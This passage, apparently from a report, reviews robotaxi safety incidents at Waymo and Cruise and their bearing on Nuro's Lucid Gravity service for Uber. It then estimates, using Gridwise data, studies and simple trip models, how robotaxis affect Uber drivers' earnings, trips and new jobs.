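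Waymo knew about the storm and still had cars on streets that flooded, which was an operational failure. The cars' perception may have failed too, because cameras capture the surface of the water, which can look much the same whether the water is two inches or two feet deep. Waymo paused its San Francisco service before the next storm, which was probably the right response.

The Gravity's limit of light rain would keep it out of some of these situations, but it could still encounter flooded streets. Water can stay on a street for hours after the rain ends, and an unusually high tide can flood a road in dry weather. The Gravity is also meant to stop and wait out storms, so it needs to choose a spot that won't flood.

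### Waymo's recalls

A robotaxi company usually carries out a software recall by sending an update to the whole fleet, so the cars don't have to go to a workshop. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). It issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars could illegally pass stopped school buses. It recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026, after some had driven into construction zones, and 4,488 in November 2026.

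The growing numbers mostly reflect the growth of Waymo's fleet. All the cars run much the same software, so a flaw in one is usually present in thousands, whereas a human driver who misjudges a school bus endangers only the people near one car. But Waymo can correct the flaw in every car within days, which is not possible with human drivers.

#### School buses

A remote worker gave a Waymo incorrect information, which led it to drive past a stopped school bus. Both remote assistance and the driving software failed, because the software should have stopped for the bus whatever the worker said.

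Nuro says its software can override risky advice, but the claim would be more convincing if backed by results from tests with school buses, including some in which a remote worker deliberately gives the car the wrong advice. These tests should matter a lot to parents in Palo Alto and Mountain View.

#### Construction zones

A driverless car that drives into a construction zone has either failed to detect the cones and barriers or detected them and still planned a path between them. The June recall doesn't seem to have ended the problem, since construction zones also led to the DMV's freeway ban in November. Waymo's freeway fix wasn't ready when the November recall became public.

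The Gravity avoids the most dangerous version of this problem for now because its driverless permit effectively keeps it off freeways, but it will still encounter road works on suburban streets. Nuro says it lets live sensor data correct the map. That is the right approach to newly closed lanes, but it doesn't show how often the Gravity handles them correctly.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

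Cruise, which General Motors owned, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until one crash ended its driverless service. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's perception system first failed to recognize that a person was trapped beneath it. Its planning system then made things worse by having the car pull out of traffic, which is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

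Cruise also failed to properly inform regulators. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24 and said that the video Cruise had first shown officials ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere that month.

The crash alone might have led to a suspension, since the car had dragged an injured person. But the dispute over the video made it much harder for regulators to trust anything else Cruise told them, and they depend on companies for most of what they know about a crash, including the video and the car's own data. In another case, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, but Waymo kept its permits.

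According to Nuro's Texas guide, the Gravity won't try to drive itself after a crash. That rule would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise case if the car had recognized the collision. It is less clear what the Gravity would do if it misidentified a person underneath it as a wheel fault, because leaving the traffic lane may be safer after a fault. Roof-mounted sensors can't see under the car, so Nuro needs another way to distinguish a trapped person from a wheel fault, such as having a remote worker check the video before the car moves.

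### Why Waymo's record doesn't transfer to the Gravity

Cruise's record is also the best evidence that one robotaxi can be much less safe than another. Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, on many of the same kinds of streets. An early comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), found that Cruise had a higher crash rate, so a prediction based on Waymo's record would have been too optimistic. The samples were small, at about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

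Some advantages probably carry over. Robotaxis don't get drunk or look at phones, and Jang found that automated cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead, even with Waymo, the largest operator, excluded. But most of the remaining driverless crashes in that data were Cruise's, so Cruise's cars also seem to have been good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, and this didn't prevent the company's worst failure.

Everything else depends on the company. Nuro has its own software, sensors and remote staff, and sets its own weather limits. Waymo's record shows that a driverless car can be much safer than the average human driver, but Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to places where Waymo hasn't driven yet. Cruise had state permits and ambitions similar to Waymo's, and its cars were on the road at the same time.

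Nuro could allow a direct comparison by publishing the Gravity's driverless miles by month and city. The IIHS researchers want the federal government to require every operator to publish these figures.

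## Effects on Uber's human drivers

Uber's human drivers have not yet lost any measurable work to the Lucid Gravity. The test fleet of about 100 cars is split between California and Texas and carries no paying passengers. Estimates of how a larger fleet would affect drivers must start with evidence from cities where robotaxis already carry the public.

### Drivers' pay and trips in five robotaxi cities

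Most of the US figures come from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers, summarized an early analysis of hourly pay in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix. Gridwise Analytics (2026) added Atlanta and counted trips per hour, and Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* extended the data to mid-2026.

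| Measure | Period | Robotaxi cities | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay | One year, early analysis | Down 3.8% to 6.9% | Up 1.0% in markets without robotaxis |
| Trips per hour | Fourth quarter, 2024 to 2025 | Down 5.3% | Down 2.6% nationwide |
| Platform's fee per trip | Second quarter, 2024 to 2026 | Down 13.8%, to $2.25 | Up 19.2%, to $3.54 |

Drivers who complete fewer trips per hour generally spend more time waiting. For a driver who used to average one trip every 30 minutes, including the wait, a 5.3% drop in trips per hour adds about 1.7 minutes per trip.

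These figures are consistent with robotaxis taking work from drivers, but they can't prove it. Gridwise compares a few large cities with the rest of the country, so a local slowdown or a rush of new drivers would also affect the results, and the company warns that it can't isolate the effect of robotaxis. Austin, for example, had only about 100 Waymos at the time of the early analysis, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. That is probably too few to lower pay across the city by several percent.

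In the newest data, San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier. The median fare stayed at $16.95 while the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64, so much of the gain probably came from Uber and Lyft taking a smaller share of fares. Competition from Waymo may have forced them to lower their fees. But quarterly earnings also rise when people work longer hours, so the increase doesn't show that hourly pay rose.

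Los Angeles drivers did worse. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also relies on Gridwise, reports that they have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The platforms' fee rate there fell by only 3.3%, compared with 46% in San Francisco.

#### Austin and Atlanta

Austin and Atlanta are the closest match for the Gravity service, because Uber assigns trips there to both Waymos and human drivers. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that drivers there are "making more money", and that Uber is recruiting fewer new ones, partly to protect existing drivers' earnings. According to The Rideshare Guy, a spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that Uber spends less on driver marketing in some cities because more people are signing up anyway.

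The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union, by contrast, reports lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo's launch in June 2025. The union has screenshots and anecdotes but no combined data, and its representative Liza Ramsey accepts that fuel and insurance costs may have contributed, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Uber could resolve the disagreement by publishing hourly earnings and driver numbers for both cities before and after the launch.

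#### Two studies from Asia

In a better-controlled study, Yu and coauthors examined taxi drivers in Wuhan, China, after Baidu introduced its Apollo Go robotaxis. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. From more than 200,000 daily observations, they estimated that robotaxis cut the drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. The drivers also reported longer hours and more stress. These traditional taxi drivers were competing with another company's fleet, so their position was more like that of Uber drivers competing with rides booked through Waymo's own app.

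*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang et al., 2025) studied an Asian platform that offers robotaxis and human drivers in one app, as Uber plans to. When a customer requested both, availability at that moment determined which car came, so chance largely decided who got a robotaxi. Customers who rode in one then took 23.2% more total rides a week and 10.2% more regular rides, meaning those requested without the robotaxi option.

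That is the best evidence that a robotaxi can bring human drivers extra work, though some of the extra rides came from customers who switched from rival apps and so were not new for drivers as a whole. Customers who used several apps also took fewer rides on the platform in areas its robotaxis didn't serve.

### When drivers lose trips and when they gain them

A robotaxi takes trips that a human would otherwise have driven. But if it shortens waits, lowers fares or simply attracts curious riders, the total number of trips grows, and drivers get some of the growth. If human drivers gave *T* trips a day before the robotaxis came, demand grows by a share *g*, and the robotaxis give *R* trips, the drivers are left with

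*human trips = T(1 + g) − R*

Drivers gain trips only if *gT* is larger than *R*. Uber doesn't publish local figures, so this example assumes that its drivers give 10,000 trips a day in the four test cities. It also assumes that each Gravity gives 24 trips a day, about the same as each Waymo car in the spring.

| Gravitys | Robotaxi trips | Growth in demand | Human trips | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
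| 30 | 720 | 10% | 10,280 | +3% |
| 100 | 2,400 | 10% | 8,600 | −14% |
| 100 | 2,400 | 24% | 10,000 | None |
| 100 | 2,400 | 30% | 10,600 | +6% |
| 300 | 7,200 | 30% | 5,800 | −42% |

Robotaxis can therefore help drivers while the fleet is small but hurt them once it grows large. If demand grew by the 23.2% that Shen and colleagues measured, drivers would lose trips once robotaxis provided more than about 19% of all trips. That threshold is too high, because the 23.2% applies to people who had ridden in a robotaxi, and many Uber customers won't have.

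Drivers' earnings also depend on how many drivers there are. If 500 drivers shared the original 10,000 trips, each had 20 a day. With 8,600 trips left, each would have about 17. But if the number of drivers fell to 430, because some quit or Uber recruited fewer replacements, each would still have 20. Khosrowshahi's claim about earnings could therefore be true even if the total work for human drivers had shrunk.

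#### Does demand really grow?

Robotaxis have not so far attracted riders mainly through lower fares. In San Francisco, Waymo rides still cost about 12.7% more than Uber rides in a comparison by the price-tracking company Obi, reported by The Rideshare Guy. If Uber charges the same fare for a Gravity as for a human-driven car, any growth will have to come from shorter waits or from people who prefer a robotaxi.

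Rider receipts offer some evidence that robotaxis increase total rideshare use. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared the first halves of 2025 and 2026 in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the Bay Area. Uber trips fell by 13.8% among riders who had started using Waymo's app and by 13.2% among those who never had. The Waymo users' total trips, including Uber and Lyft, rose by 11%. But the sample included only 268 Waymo users, who were already unusually heavy Uber users and chose to try Waymo, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without it.

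#### Which trips are left

Drivers would probably keep the busiest hours and the trips a Gravity can't make, which under Nuro's present permit include trips on freeways, in San Francisco or in heavy rain. On the earlier cost assumptions, sending an idle Gravity on a seven-mile trip costs Uber about $4 in electricity, maintenance and Nuro's fee. That leaves out the cost of the car, which Uber pays whether or not the car moves. A human driver would expect far more than $4, so Uber would usually save money by sending the Gravity first and leaving the remaining trips to drivers.

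This could leave drivers with fewer hours of work even if each hour paid well. In the earlier example of an area that needs 100 cars most of the day and 400 for four busy hours, adding 100 robotaxis cuts the drivers' work from 3,600 car-hours a day to 1,200, all in the busy period. Four hours of work a day would suit someone who drives after another job, but not someone who needs eight hours of fares.

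Uber also can't assume that drivers will always be available. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, 2024) models a platform that fully controls its robotaxis while its drivers pursue their own interests. Under one simple strategy, "AV-first", the platform plans the robotaxis' trips without accounting for how drivers will react. If Uber did this, drivers who kept losing the easy trips could move to another area or quit, and Uber would have to pay more to get them back for the evening rush.

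### How many Gravitys it would take

A fall of about 5% in trips by human drivers seems a reasonable threshold for a measurable effect, because smaller changes have been hard to attribute to robotaxis. The table is based on 24 trips per Gravity per day and no growth in demand. The daily trip totals are rough assumptions.

| Area | Human trips a day | Gravitys needed for a 5% fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
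| Four test cities | 10,000 | 21 |
| Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | 100,000 | 208 |
| Whole Bay Area | 300,000 | 625 |

Drivers who stay around Palo Alto might notice a few dozen Gravitys in paid service, but an effect probably wouldn't appear in regional earnings data until there were several hundred. As a rough check, Waymo had more than 600 cars in Los Angeles in October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025), and Gridwise found that drivers' trips per hour there had fallen by nearly 10% that quarter.

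Uber hopes to have just over 2,000 driverless vehicles from all its partners worldwide by the end of 2027, so the Gravity alone is unlikely to affect Uber's Bay Area drivers until close to then. Researchers will also struggle to separate its effect from that of Waymo, which already has a much larger fleet in the region.

### Uber's view of the transition

Uber now acknowledges in a white paper (2026) that self-driving cars may eventually leave many drivers with less work, including some who use the app as a safety net. The company favors a gradual move to a "hybrid" network of robotaxis and human drivers. Axios reported in *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) that Uber expects the two to share its platform for many years.

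Khosrowshahi thinks robots could handle most rides within 20 years, according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). Robotaxis now make up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026). To reach half of trips in 20 years, their share would have to double about every three years.

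Uber's policy chief, Javi Correoso, told officials in Washington, DC that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. That figure is plausible if a robotaxi gives 24 rides a day and a typical part-time driver gives six. At that ratio, 100 Gravitys would displace 400 drivers, and Uber's full order of 35,000 Lucids would displace 140,000. But Correoso was arguing for a rule requiring that customers be able to choose a human driver, so Uber had a reason to use a high figure.

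Uber's proposal to reserve 85% of rides in New Jersey for human drivers could still leave them with fewer trips. If robotaxis took the other 15%, total demand would have to grow by about 18% to keep the number of trips they drive level. The provision is not in the pending bill, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules*. Sellers reported that Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, welcomed the delay Uber's lobbying has helped cause but isn't counting on the company's support to last.

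### What drivers and unions want

At a rally in San Francisco on March 2, 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers joined Teamsters, firefighters and city workers to demand that Waymos leave the streets until there are guarantees on safety, transparency, emergency coordination and jobs, according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*. The Atlanta union's more modest demands are caps on fleets, a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, and a fee of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants.

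The fee wouldn't replace much lost income. If 100 Gravitys each gave 24 rides a day, it would raise between $438,000 and $876,000 a year. Split among the 400 drivers Correoso estimates the cars would displace, that is about $1,100 to $2,200 each. Axios reported that Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers.

#### California's bargaining law

California drivers may gain influence through collective bargaining. A 2025 law, AB 1340, protects their right to organize, choose a union and negotiate terms with ride-hailing companies, according to the Office of Assemblymember Berman (2025). Drivers remain independent contractors. Uber and Lyft agreed to support the measure alongside a bill to reduce the companies' insurance requirements, according to the law firm Proskauer.

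No union has yet announced that it has won recognition under the law. By June 2026, the California Gig Workers Union had shown that 10% of active drivers supported it, which entitled it to a list of all active drivers. It needs 30% to bargain, and a rival group may compete with it, Wolverton (2026) reported in *SEIU-backed group takes big step in unionizing Uber, Lyft drivers* for the *San Francisco Examiner*. Low pay, fuel prices and secrecy about how the apps calculate pay have motivated the campaign, according to Buhl (2026) in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*.

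A union could try to bargain over how Uber divides trips between drivers and robotaxis, but it is unclear whether Uber would have to negotiate about that. A deal that raised pay without protecting drivers' share of trips could backfire. Shen and colleagues cite a model by Castro and Frazelle in which higher wages lead the platform to add robotaxis and leave fewer rides for humans. On the earlier cost assumptions, a Gravity costs about $24 an hour to run, so a raise from $20 to $30 an hour would give Uber a reason to buy more of them.

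### New jobs in depots and remote assistance

Robotaxis also create some work. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). The Gravity service will need staff for its depots, remote assistance and rider support, but Uber and Nuro don't appear to have published how many of these jobs there will be or what they will pay.

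The earlier cost estimate gives a rough idea of how much human work robotaxis replace and create. A hundred Gravitys driving ten hours a day replace 1,000 hours of human driving. One remote worker for every 20 cars adds 50 hours of work. The estimate also allows $4,000 a day for cleaning and depots, which would pay for another 133 hours if all of it went to staff who cost $30 an hour. The total of about 183 hours is less than a fifth of the driving replaced, though it leaves out mechanics and rider support.

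The new jobs also won't suit everyone who loses work. Depots need people on fixed shifts, while many drivers chose Uber because they could set their own hours. A night shift cleaning cars would be a poor replacement for driving a few hours between school runs, even if it paid more per hour. The remote assistance jobs may also be outside the Bay Area.
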